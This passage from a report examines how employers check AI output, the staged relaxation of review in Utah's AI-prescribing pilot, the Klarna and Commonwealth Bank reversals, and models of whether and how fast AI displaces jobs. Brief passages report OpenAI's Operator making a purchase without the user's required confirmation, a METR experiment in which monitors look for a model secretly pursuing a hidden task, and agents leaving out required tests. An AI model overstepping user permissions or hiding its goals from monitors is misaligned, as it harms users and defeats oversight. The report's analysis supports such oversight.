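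Recipients can't always refuse workslop. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passes between colleagues at the same level, but 16% of respondents had received it from managers or others above them. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19%, said AI moved work to the recipient instead of eliminating it. One complained that colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it are "subcontracting the work to ME". Recipients also looked for signs that a person had read the document, and trusted the sender less if they found none.

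*AI Debt* (2026) argues that the same thing happens outside companies, when judges have to check filings that lawyers didn't, or teachers have to check students' essays. It compares this to borrowing, except that someone other than the borrower often repays the debt. The paper doesn't measure the total, but its argument explains how an individual can really save time while the organisation gains much less. If a lawyer saves an hour by not checking citations, the court and the opposing side may lose more than an hour.

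### Ways to check less

Employers have several alternatives to reading every AI output. Suppose an AI answers 5,000 customer enquiries a day and gets 100 of them wrong, and that an attentive reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the answers they read. The invented figures below illustrate how differently the methods balance human effort against the errors that remain.

| Method | Answers a person reads | Errors nobody catches |
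|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 100 |
| Attentive review of every answer | 5,000 | 20 |
| Inattentive review of every answer, catching half the errors | 5,000 | 50 |
| Review of the fifth of answers the AI is least sure of, containing 70 errors | 1,000 | 44 |
| Review of answers flagged by a second AI, which flags 60 errors and 5% of correct answers | 305 | 52 |
| Review of a random 2% after sending | 100 | about 98 |

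With full review, a representative reads each answer before the customer does and corrects it if necessary. The company saves the time it would take to write the answers but still needs enough staff to read all 5,000. If those staff lose concentration, they catch fewer errors than attentive reviewers who read only a fifth of the answers.

Sampling takes the least time, but it does little for customers who have already received a wrong answer. It is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI fails, so that the company can fix a recurring problem or bring back closer review. Uncommon faults can take a long time to show up in a sample. A fault that affects one enquiry in a thousand harms five customers a day, and a 2% sample would take about ten days on average to include one of them. By then the fault would have affected about 50 people.

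Some workplaces have staff check only the cases where the AI reports low confidence, or the kinds of case the company doesn't trust it to handle. This saves most of the reading, but nobody checks the answers that the AI gets confidently wrong. The Claude Code sessions show that an agent might rarely ask for help unless a rule requires it.

AI models can also choose to check work too often. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 simulated situations where they had to decide whether to rely on a partner's work, test it or help with it. The costs and probabilities were known, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. In 32 situations where testing wasn't worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 tested 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one of them, six models ran a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046. The exception was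 GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 situations. These decisions are harder in real workplaces, where the probabilities aren't given.

Automated tests check every answer against fixed rules, such as whether a refund equals the price the customer paid. They cost almost nothing to run, but they find only the problems that their author thought of. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of what a task required while leaving out documentation or tests that the project also demanded, so a check of the core alone would have passed incomplete work.

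**A second model as checker.** One AI answers and another looks for mistakes, so people read only what the second one flags. In the example, adding a third model that also finds 60% of errors would reduce the unflagged errors from 40 to 16 if its misses were unrelated to the second model's, but all 40 would remain if both models missed the same errors.

The checker also has to be good enough for the agent it watches. In an experiment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions for signs that it was secretly pursuing an additional task, and the reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. The experiment tested for hidden goals, not honest mistakes, but a company could have the same problem with mistakes if it upgrades its agent and keeps its old, cheap checker.

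A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared 278,790 code review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Conversations led to related code changes more often when people reviewed code written by people than when the conversations involved an AI agent. The AI's comments may have been less useful, or the programmers may have been quicker to ignore them.

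**A company can limit AI to actions that people can undo or that risk little money.** It might let an agent draft a refund but hold the payment for a day, or let it issue refunds only up to $50. Mistakes then do less harm, so fewer of them are worth looking for. Programmers already work this way to some extent, since they can reverse a commit. The method fails if nobody notices the mistake before the payment goes out, or if the agent gets around the limit. Rabanser and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. A limit is safer if the payment system enforces it than if the agent is only told to follow it.

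Employees often fix AI output without telling anyone. This protects customers and takes none of a manager's time, but it also hides how often the AI fails. Software projects keep a record of some of these repairs. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a study of 4,550 pull requests written by AI agents, in which people later corrected many problems with logging, the records a program keeps of its own activity. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes engineers helping colleagues whose AI-built software was incomplete. When a customer service representative rewrites an AI's reply before sending it, the company may record only that the customer got a good answer. A manager who relies on that record could conclude that the AI can now work without the representative.

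### Reviewers who stop looking closely

Reviewing AI output is tiring, and it gets duller as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Simon Willison, a prominent developer who reports that supervising AI agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. A representative who reads 250 answers a day would find about five errors if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, but only one every two days if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Reading less carefully makes sense once errors are rare enough, but people may do so because the answers look good, before anyone has established that errors are rare.

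The coding sessions contain possible signs of this. When the agent wrote almost all the code, people kept 65% of its lines, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Yet the mostly agent-written code they committed introduced 0.47 apparent security weaknesses per thousand lines, about three times the rate for jointly written code and four times the rate for code written by people alone. An automated scanner found these weaknesses, so the developers could have found them too.

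Baumann and colleagues are cautious about the cause. People may have kept more of the code because it suited them better, and vibe-coded projects may have differed from the start. The developers objected to the agent's work about as often when vibe coding as at other times, but they might have been objecting to what they could see on the screen, such as a button in the wrong place, without reading the code behind it. Baumann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people using AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident about its security.

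An employer can test its reviewers by slipping known mistakes into their queue and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, a low number of reported errors could mean either that the AI is working well or that the reviewers aren't reading its output.

### Relaxing the checks in stages

Utah has planned how doctors will reduce their checking of an AI that prescribes acne treatment. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

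For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions after they take effect. After that, they check a weekly sample.

Moving to the second stage cuts patients' waiting time more than doctors' work, because someone still reviews every case. The review now happens after the prescription is issued, so a doctor who finds a mistake can only contact the patient and change the treatment. Doctors save a large amount of time only when they move to reviewing a weekly sample, because most patients then get a prescription that no doctor ever looks at.

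The early stages can reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If doctors found nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. But a serious mistake that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases. These calculations assume that the doctors catch every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

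An employer could relax its checks on customer service or bookkeeping in the same way. Demand for reviewers would then stay high during the trial and drop sharply when the employer moved to sampling, even if the AI hadn't changed. The drop would come sooner at companies that handle more cases, since a large call centre gets through 500 enquiries in a morning and a small office might take a year.

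### Two companies that changed course

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. Union members reported that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted its assessment of the jobs had been wrong.

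The reversal and the admission are on record, but it is less clear why the bank still needed the staff. The bot may have answered badly and made customers call again, or it may have handled simple calls well while other calls increased. If the union's account is right, the bank was using overtime and team leaders to cover a staff shortage that its figure for reduced calls didn't show.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, resulting in "lower quality", and was recruiting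 people so that customers could always speak to a person.

The 700 figure was Klarna's own estimate of the work done, not a count of people it had dismissed, and many of its agents worked for contractors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to advertise savings from AI. It didn't publish figures on how far quality had fallen, or on how much of the problem came from wrong answers rather than from customers wanting to talk to a person. Klarna kept the assistant after it changed course, and in November 2025 it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

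## If AI does most of a job, does the worker keep it?

Klarna's AI assistant took over most of the company's customer service chats, but Klarna still recruited people for customers who wanted to talk to a person. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that many jobs could go the same way. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* also raises the possibility that firms will need fewer workers. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents might give better advice and attract more clients, or the firm might need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends partly on how much the automated work is worth without the rest of the job.

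### When the remaining task becomes more valuable

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one bad part spoils the whole. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed when a single seal, called an O-ring, failed. A worker in the model has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, and each task gets better the longer they spend on it. With two tasks:

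value of the work = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2

Suppose an insurance claims handler closes ten claims a day, spending four hours establishing the facts and four negotiating settlements. The quality of each task is 1, and the day's work is worth $600 to the insurer. AI then takes over the fact-finding and does it as well as the handler did. The handler can now spend all eight hours negotiating the same ten claims, which doubles the quality of the negotiating to 2 and the value of the day's work to $1,200. Even if the AI's fact-finding were only half as good as the handler's, the insurer would be no worse off.

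An exposure index would score this job at 50%, since AI can do one of its two tasks. But the whole $1,200 depends on the handler, because if nobody negotiates, the second quality is zero and so is the product. An insurer that pays the handler $400 a day can afford to pay more, and may have to if its competitors want the same people. If each task were instead worth $300 by itself, half the handler's contribution would be gone, because the insurer could dismiss the handler and keep $300 of the value. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement when tasks depend on each other, as they do here.

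The gain is less certain when AI does most of the job. In the general version of Imas's model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, if AI takes over one of ten equally important tasks in a job, the value of the work rises as long as the AI is at least 39% as good at that task as the worker was. If it takes over nine, it has to be at least 77% as good at each, because weak work on nine tasks compounds. If the AI is 90% as good, the value nearly quadruples, but if it is 70% as good, the value falls by 60%, however carefully the worker does the last task.

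The model assumes that twice the time produces twice the quality, which isn't true of a lot of office work. A second hour on a simple claim might barely improve the settlement. The insurer would then prefer the handler to settle twenty claims a day at the old standard, and if the number of claims stays the same, it needs half as many handlers.

### Where the protection ends

The handler's position depends on AI being bad at negotiating. Suppose it gradually improves. The table ignores the cost of running the AI.

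| AI's quality at negotiating | Day's work with the handler | Day's work by AI alone | What the handler adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| 0.5 | $1,200 | $300 | $900 |
| 1 | $1,200 | $600 | $600 |
| 1.5 | $1,200 | $900 | $300 |
| 2 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |

A handler who costs $400 a day is worth keeping until the AI's quality reaches about 1.3, still clearly below the handler's 2. If the handler's pay has risen to $800, that point comes at about 0.7. So the pay rise that automation made possible also means the insurer would do better without the handler sooner, unless the handler accepts a pay cut. Until then, the handler produces as much as before, and the insurer's headcount would not show that the job is at risk.

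Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. In Imas's example, automating a task costs $10 million. An employer who spends that when the worker has 19 other tasks still pays the worker, but one who spends it on the only task left saves the whole wage. A reader of the essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Demirer and colleagues showed that AI chains can produce a similarly sudden change, because one check can cover several steps.

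Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, whose job has seven or eight tasks and scores much higher on exposure to AI.

Links between tasks can delay automation for decades without preventing it. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) studied the US telephone company AT&T, where operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half the workforce. Mechanical switching eventually eliminated the operators' jobs. Inventors had built it in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish, because nearly everything else the company did depended on how operators worked.

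An occupation can also survive while many of its workers lose their jobs. When automation removes the simpler tasks, as it did for accounting clerks, fewer people qualify for what remains. Autor and Thompson studied 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to shrink. Rising pay is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which average pay in the jobs people still hold can keep rising while the number of those jobs collapses.

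Who keeps a job also depends on how the employer divides the work. Suppose an assistant establishes the facts of each claim and a senior adjuster negotiates. If the adjuster runs the fact-finding AI, the adjuster's job gets broader and the assistant's disappears. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job and eliminate the less expert one.

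### The case that better models won't bring mass layoffs

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe software engineering as a three-layer sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, design and write the program, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. AI has made the middle layer take much less effort. They argue that the outer two will keep needing people even if AI becomes much more capable.

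They first argue that execution was never most of the work. Studies have found that programmers spend anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If coding took no time, an engineer at the low end of that range could produce 10% more, and one at the high end about 150% more. AI already does much of the coding, so they think even an instant and perfect coding agent would change little from here.

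Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep making decisions, but different ones. Once an AI can make a particular decision well, every competitor can buy the same decision, so a company can stand out only through the choices that AI can't yet make. If any firm can generate a good checkout page, for example, people will spend their time deciding what to sell and to whom. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

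Accountability is the strongest part of the case because it would still apply if AI became reliable. A bank needs someone who understands its payment system well enough to answer to customers, regulators and courts when the system fails. Today's AI makes mistakes that could ruin a firm that released important code without anyone reading it. Even if AI stopped making such mistakes, societies could still require human responsibility through law and professional norms, as liability rules already do in many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. They expect most other professions to be better protected than software, which has few regulatory barriers.

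US statistics on programming fit this account. They have long separated programmers, who mainly execute, from software engineers, who also decide and deliver. The number of programmer jobs has been falling for years, and those jobs pay much less than software engineering jobs. This is a bad sign for anyone whose job is mainly execution, including many beginners.

The claim that the middle layer is already squeezed applies less well outside software. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) cites a national survey in which about 40% of Americans used generative AI for work, but only about 5% of working hours involved it. AI may therefore have hardly begun to affect staffing in most occupations.

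### The case that a small team can decide and answer for everything

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, when it had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of the council's work. Those ten would still brief the president, testify to Congress, talk to outside economists and defend the council's conclusions. About 70% of the jobs would therefore be gone, even though people would still make the decisions and answer for the results.

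Furman also worked at the council as a junior economist in the 1990s, tracking data and drafting memos and speeches for the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Furman believes AI under their direction could easily do 95% of that job. The other 5% was looking after Stiglitz on trips, which once meant replacing a stained tie. Furman thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, may be safer than senior economists who mostly write analysis, because the junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions.

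The argument from accountability has a gap, because a law can require a person to answer for a piece of work but rarely fixes how many people that takes. Suppose a software team of 100 spends 30% of its time deciding, 40% executing and 30% delivering. If AI takes over all the execution, 60 people can produce the same software. If it also halves the time that deciding and delivering take, 30 can. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reaches a related result in a model of a company hierarchy. Under certain assumptions about costs, adopting AI leads to fewer layers of management, with each manager responsible for more workers or agents. The paper presents this as a conditional result, not a forecast.

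Checking may also come to need less skill, as inventory clerks' work did. If an AI highlights the contract clause that supports each of its claims, a less experienced reviewer may be able to do checks that once required a lawyer. The jobs would survive, but less experienced workers might replace the lawyers in them.

AI can do some of the work in the outer layers too. Goldsmith-Pinkham separates verification, which is checking whether the output is correct, from judgement, which is deciding whether it is what anyone wanted. Test suites already do some of the verification. METR's ratings of AI-designed tests showed some recent progress on judgement. Designing a test is only one narrow kind of decision, but it is the kind that was supposed to stay with people.

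Others go further than Furman. Anton Korinek, an economist quoted in Tawil's survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), thinks that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if developers achieve artificial general intelligence. The survey also describes a fear that competition from new companies built around AI will speed up displacement. An established bank may keep its engineers out of caution, but a start-up can offer the same service with five people, and the bank will then have to cut costs or lose customers.

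Furman's estimate is one person's judgement, and Furman warns that the essay contains almost no data. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the council, replied that producing memos was never the point. Sahm sees the council's most important job as stopping bad ideas, which AI models tend not to do, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo as a council staffer in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. In Sahm's experience, the newest staff were often the best at noticing problems, because they hadn't yet absorbed all of the profession's doctrines.

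Ten people can also take responsibility for only so much work. Someone who signs off more than they can read is only nominally responsible, and if the errors they miss do enough harm, the employer may eventually hire again. On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect that people will stay involved in important work, but weaker reasons to expect that as many people will be needed. Their case for the number of jobs relies on a separate argument that customers will want far more software.

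### Whether customers want more

The number of jobs in an occupation is the amount it produces multiplied by the labour each unit takes. If AI halves the labour per unit, employment stays the same only if output doubles. In the software team above, where AI does all the execution, output has to rise by two-thirds to keep all 100 people. If AI also halves the labour in the other layers, output has to more than triple.

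Customers usually buy more when the price falls, and economists call the strength of that response the elasticity of demand. If labour is the only cost, halving it halves the price, and employment becomes:

½ × 2^elasticity

Employment falls to 71% of its old level with an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same with 1, and rises to 141% with 1.5. The elasticity needed to keep employment steady is often higher than 1, the dividing line Imas uses. If wages make up 60% of costs, halving the labour cuts the price by only 30%, and sales double only if the elasticity is about 1.9. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and customers have no reason to buy more.

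Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software will grow enough to keep software engineers employed. The amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on roughly 100 million lines of code. US programming jobs went from almost none in 1950 to millions, even as each line became easier to write. In farming, by contrast, mechanisation destroyed most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that phone apps compete for limited attention, but they expect the growth to come from software that businesses use. Lawyers or accountants may build some of that software themselves with AI, so demand could soar without creating many jobs for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because people made similar predictions about older programming languages and were wrong.

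Claims handling is closer to farming, because people don't have more car accidents when claims become cheaper to process. An insurer that lowers its premiums might win customers from a rival, but the rival then has fewer claims to handle, so the industry as a whole gains little work. If AI doubles the number of claims each handler can settle, insurers need only about half as many handlers, even if those who remain earn more than before.

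It isn't always obvious which kind of work a job involves. A council that advises one president looks like the fixed kind, because the president has only so much time to read. But Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools at two federal offices and says "we needed more economists rather than fewer" because faster research led to more requests for it (Irwin, 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*). Mulligan gives no figures, and an office that is the first to offer quick answers may attract work from slower ones.

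### Who will check the work in ten years?

People need experience to decide and check, and many have gained it by doing the routine work that AI now does. The fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI suggests that fewer may get that chance. Furman says he would have cut the job he learned from. According to Irwin, Sahm replied that members of Furman's staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and publish research on trade and taxes.

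The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 people experienced enough to check AI's work. Each year 40 retire and 40 trainees finish six years of training. If firms halve their recruitment of beginners, the number of checkers stays at 1,000 for six years, because trainees hired before the cut are still finishing. The profession then loses 20 checkers a year, and after ten years of that it has 800. That is a shortage unless AI has reduced the need for checkers by at least as much.

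No single firm has much reason to prevent this. A trainee costs money now, and a competitor can hire them away as soon as they become useful. A shortage would push up experienced workers' pay and make training worthwhile again, but the new recruits would still need six years. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, likes being able to pursue an idea without depending on anyone, but she worries that if young experts don't replace ageing ones, AI will end up supplying the ideas too.

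The usual reply is that AI can train people faster. Autor and Thompson suggest that AI tools could help people with suitable training do valuable work in medicine, law and software that was previously closed to them. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom Goldsmith-Pinkham quotes, uses AI as a tutor on problems outside his field and finds it very good. But he is an expert who can already tell a sound explanation from a bad one, an ability beginners lack.

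Shorter training would stop the profession from shrinking only if it made beginners cheap enough for firms to hire more of them. Without that extra hiring, cutting the training in the example from six years to three would let about 60 people qualify sooner, but the profession would still gain 20 people a year and lose 40.

Employers could also change what beginners do. Furman thinks having junior staff mind machines all day would waste their talent. Sahm agrees, but sees that as a choice about job design. One of Sahm's hardest projects at the council began when the president asked why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans said they couldn't find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. Nobody had a good answer, so AI could have sped up the data work but not supplied one. A beginner can learn judgement from questions like that without spending years on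 routine memos, provided the employer has enough such questions and a senior colleague has time to help.

### What would tell the two views apart

Stable employment today doesn't show whether AI will eventually displace workers on a large scale. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to look like an ordinary automation technology at first, with new demand and new tasks creating work for most of the people it displaces. Much larger displacement would come only once agents can do whole jobs in many fields. Until then, this forecast would seem wrong even if it were right.

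The hours people spend deciding and checking for each finished product would be more informative. Those hours should stay high as models improve if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if Furman is right, they should fall, and small teams should produce as much as large ones with no more failures. Gans calls for records of how workers divide their time before and after they adopt AI, and for measures of how well they do the remaining tasks. Time records alone would not show whether a company has made checking quicker or stopped doing it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most serious gaps in the evidence.

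Software engineers may keep their jobs because the work still needs human judgement or because demand for software is growing. Comparing software with work whose volume hardly changes, such as insurance claims, would help separate the two explanations. If insurers keep most of their claims handlers after AI has taken over most of the work, the remaining tasks require that many people. If insurers lay off most of them while software companies keep hiring, demand has been protecting the engineers, and their jobs are safe only as long as customers keep wanting more software.

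## How quickly could large job losses arrive?

If AI could let an insurer manage with half its claims handlers, the job losses would still lag behind the release of a better model. The model has to be good enough, the insurer has to start using it, and managers have to reorganise the work around it before the number of handlers falls. Models, adoption, the organisation of work and headcount change at different speeds, and the slowest largely determines when job losses arrive.

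### Four clocks

AI models are improving much faster than employers change how they work. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Neil Thompson of MIT said on a Goldman Sachs podcast that adoption will take much longer than the growth in capabilities, because an employer also has to give the AI the right information and find the whole system worth its cost. For example, AI might handle part of the check-in at a doctor's office, but once a patient wants medical advice, the system needs access to private records.

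For the main official measure of adoption, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every reading since the Bureau adopted that question. Use rose from 17.3% of businesses in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, the latest reading.

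The last two readings use different wording. Because of an executive order, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", which it describes as the new name for AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first reading after the change dipped to 24.2%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Half of US businesses will use AI by late 2029 if use keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, or in the second half of 2028 if it keeps growing by about 50% a year. Large employers are ahead. About 41% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI by October, up from roughly 30% in February. But growth has been uneven. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at about 40% in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance in early May, and neither had changed significantly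 since December.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms reported using AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in payment data from the company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, and that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses, and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census survey has a weakness too, since only about one business in ten responds. None of these measures distinguishes a firm that writes its adverts with a chatbot from one that has automated its call centre.

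Firms have reorganised much less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to more detailed questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

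Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which a firm keeps its existing jobs and chooses which steps to give to AI, from a long run, in which it also redesigns the jobs. Most American firms still seem to be in the short run. This matters for employment because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, it found no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI in their own tasks. Struggling firms may both reorganise and cut staff, so these findings don't prove that reorganising causes the cuts, but they suggest that wider use of chatbots alone won't eliminate many jobs.

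Few businesses report that AI has changed their headcount. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question about whether AI had changed a business's total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, 2.8% an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, after AI use had grown several-fold, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

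But headcount isn't necessarily the slowest thing to change. Once managers have redesigned the work, they can stop hiring immediately and dismiss people within months. The survey answers are what one would expect if most firms hadn't yet redesigned the work. Some may have done so already and be waiting for staff to leave, but most firms use AI in so few functions that slow reorganisation is probably holding back job losses.

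### How a quiet period could end

Many firms use the same few models, so one improvement can make automation worthwhile for many of them at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model for similar work, and each would save money by reorganising once the model's success rate passes that firm's break-even point. If the break-even points are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, each percentage point of improvement makes reorganising worthwhile for another 50 firms. If 600 firms instead have break-even points between 94% and 96%, one release that raises the success rate from 94% to 96% makes it worthwhile for all 600.

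If each of those firms then cuts 20 jobs, the total is 12,000. When those jobs go depends on how long each firm takes to reorganise. If they all take 18 months, all 12,000 jobs disappear at about the same time. If the firms are spread evenly between one and five years, 3,000 jobs disappear each year for four years. A shared model therefore produces a sudden loss only if firms also reorganise at a similar speed.

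Large job losses could arrive quickly for several reasons. Software spreads without new factories, and a firm that already pays for an AI service can switch to a better model as soon as the supplier offers one. Suppliers also have a strong reason to sell products that replace workers and save their wages. 赵 reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* that, by Goldman's calculations, customers would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits that investors seem to expect.

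Competitors may copy each other's job cuts. If one insurer reduces its costs by 10% and its prices by 5%, others will lose customers at the next renewal unless they save money too. A board might also press managers to match a rival's cuts before anyone knows whether the rival's service has got worse. Some executives have already made large cuts in anticipation of AI, so employers could cut jobs before the technology is ready.

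On average, however, executives expect AI to cut few jobs. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. Across all those surveyed, the average expectation was that AI would reduce employment at their firm by 0.7% over the next three. A cut of that size across all US payrolls would be about 1.1 million jobs, fewer than US employers cut through layoffs in an ordinary month. The executives answered before the stronger models of late 2026 came out, and a few firms could be planning very large cuts even though the average is small.

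### What could keep the change slow

The same model can work well at one insurer and badly at another because their claims forms, databases and rules differ. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who also spoke to Goldman Sachs, argues that large employers need reliable, ready-made applications, which mostly don't exist yet. Leaving managers to write their own instructions for a general model is slow and gives inconsistent results. He also doubts that it makes sense for every company to build its own application. He considers coding an exception because programmers know how to instruct the models and check their work.

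This obstacle could disappear quickly. If a supplier started selling a claims-handling product that worked with the databases most insurers use, hundreds of insurers could buy it in the same year. Acemoglu's argument is a good reason to expect slow change until such products arrive, but it gives little basis for predicting the pace afterwards.

Legal and political barriers may be harder to overcome. Liability rules and regulators can keep people involved even where the AI rarely fails. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) describes a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism limit adoption enough to keep the effects on jobs manageable. In the November 2026 elections, voters opposed building data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the issue. Those votes could make computing power scarcer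 and more expensive, but they don't stop employers from using existing capacity.

Managers may also not want to cut their own teams. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports eight possible reasons from the political writer Richard Hanania, including wanting people to boss around, wanting someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and not wanting to feel like a bad person. Hanania offers no measurements, but such motives are familiar in large offices. These motives can delay cuts for a long time at a profitable company, but probably not for long at one that is running out of money.

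Automation could also slow down as it proceeds. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which AI improves using data that ordinary business activity generates, and data from one task can help automate another. The pace can vary a lot at first, but even where AI eventually takes over every task, the share that people do falls as a power law in the long run. If that share were proportional to 1/time, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. This long-run slowdown is compatible with a burst of job losses in the next few years.

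### How long earlier technologies took

Zahidi (2026), in *The Real Economics of AI and Jobs*, says that steam power, electricity and personal computers took 20 to 40 years to have a widespread effect on jobs, while the internet, spreadsheets and automatic telephone switching took 10 to 20. These ranges depend heavily on when the count starts. AT&T's automatic switching, for example, took far longer than 20 years if counted from its invention. But the change came for the operators at any one exchange when that exchange switched over, so a technology can spread slowly across a country and still eliminate most of the jobs in one workplace at once.

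AT&T is a weak guide to how quickly AI could replace workers. AI could spread faster, because AT&T had to install equipment exchange by exchange and faced little competition from faster rivals, whereas AI reaches thousands of competing firms through computers they already own. But AI could also replace workers more slowly, because AT&T's switches did one narrow job dependably and AI is less reliable. Thompson makes a similar contrast with Excel, which nobody worries will multiply two numbers wrongly. AI can do far more than Excel, but it is harder to build into a process and leave unchecked.

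Some occupations have shrunk much faster than Zahidi's ranges suggest. Goldman studied 25 occupations that technology hit especially hard, including proofreaders, typists, travel agents and bank tellers. 赵 reports that they lost an average of 25% of their jobs in the five years after the technology arrived, and photo processors lost nearly 60%. Goldman treats these losses as an upper limit because it chose the occupations where technology had reduced the demand for labour most. A 25% fall over five years is less than 6% a year, so an occupation with as much turnover as customer service could shrink that fast without layoffs.

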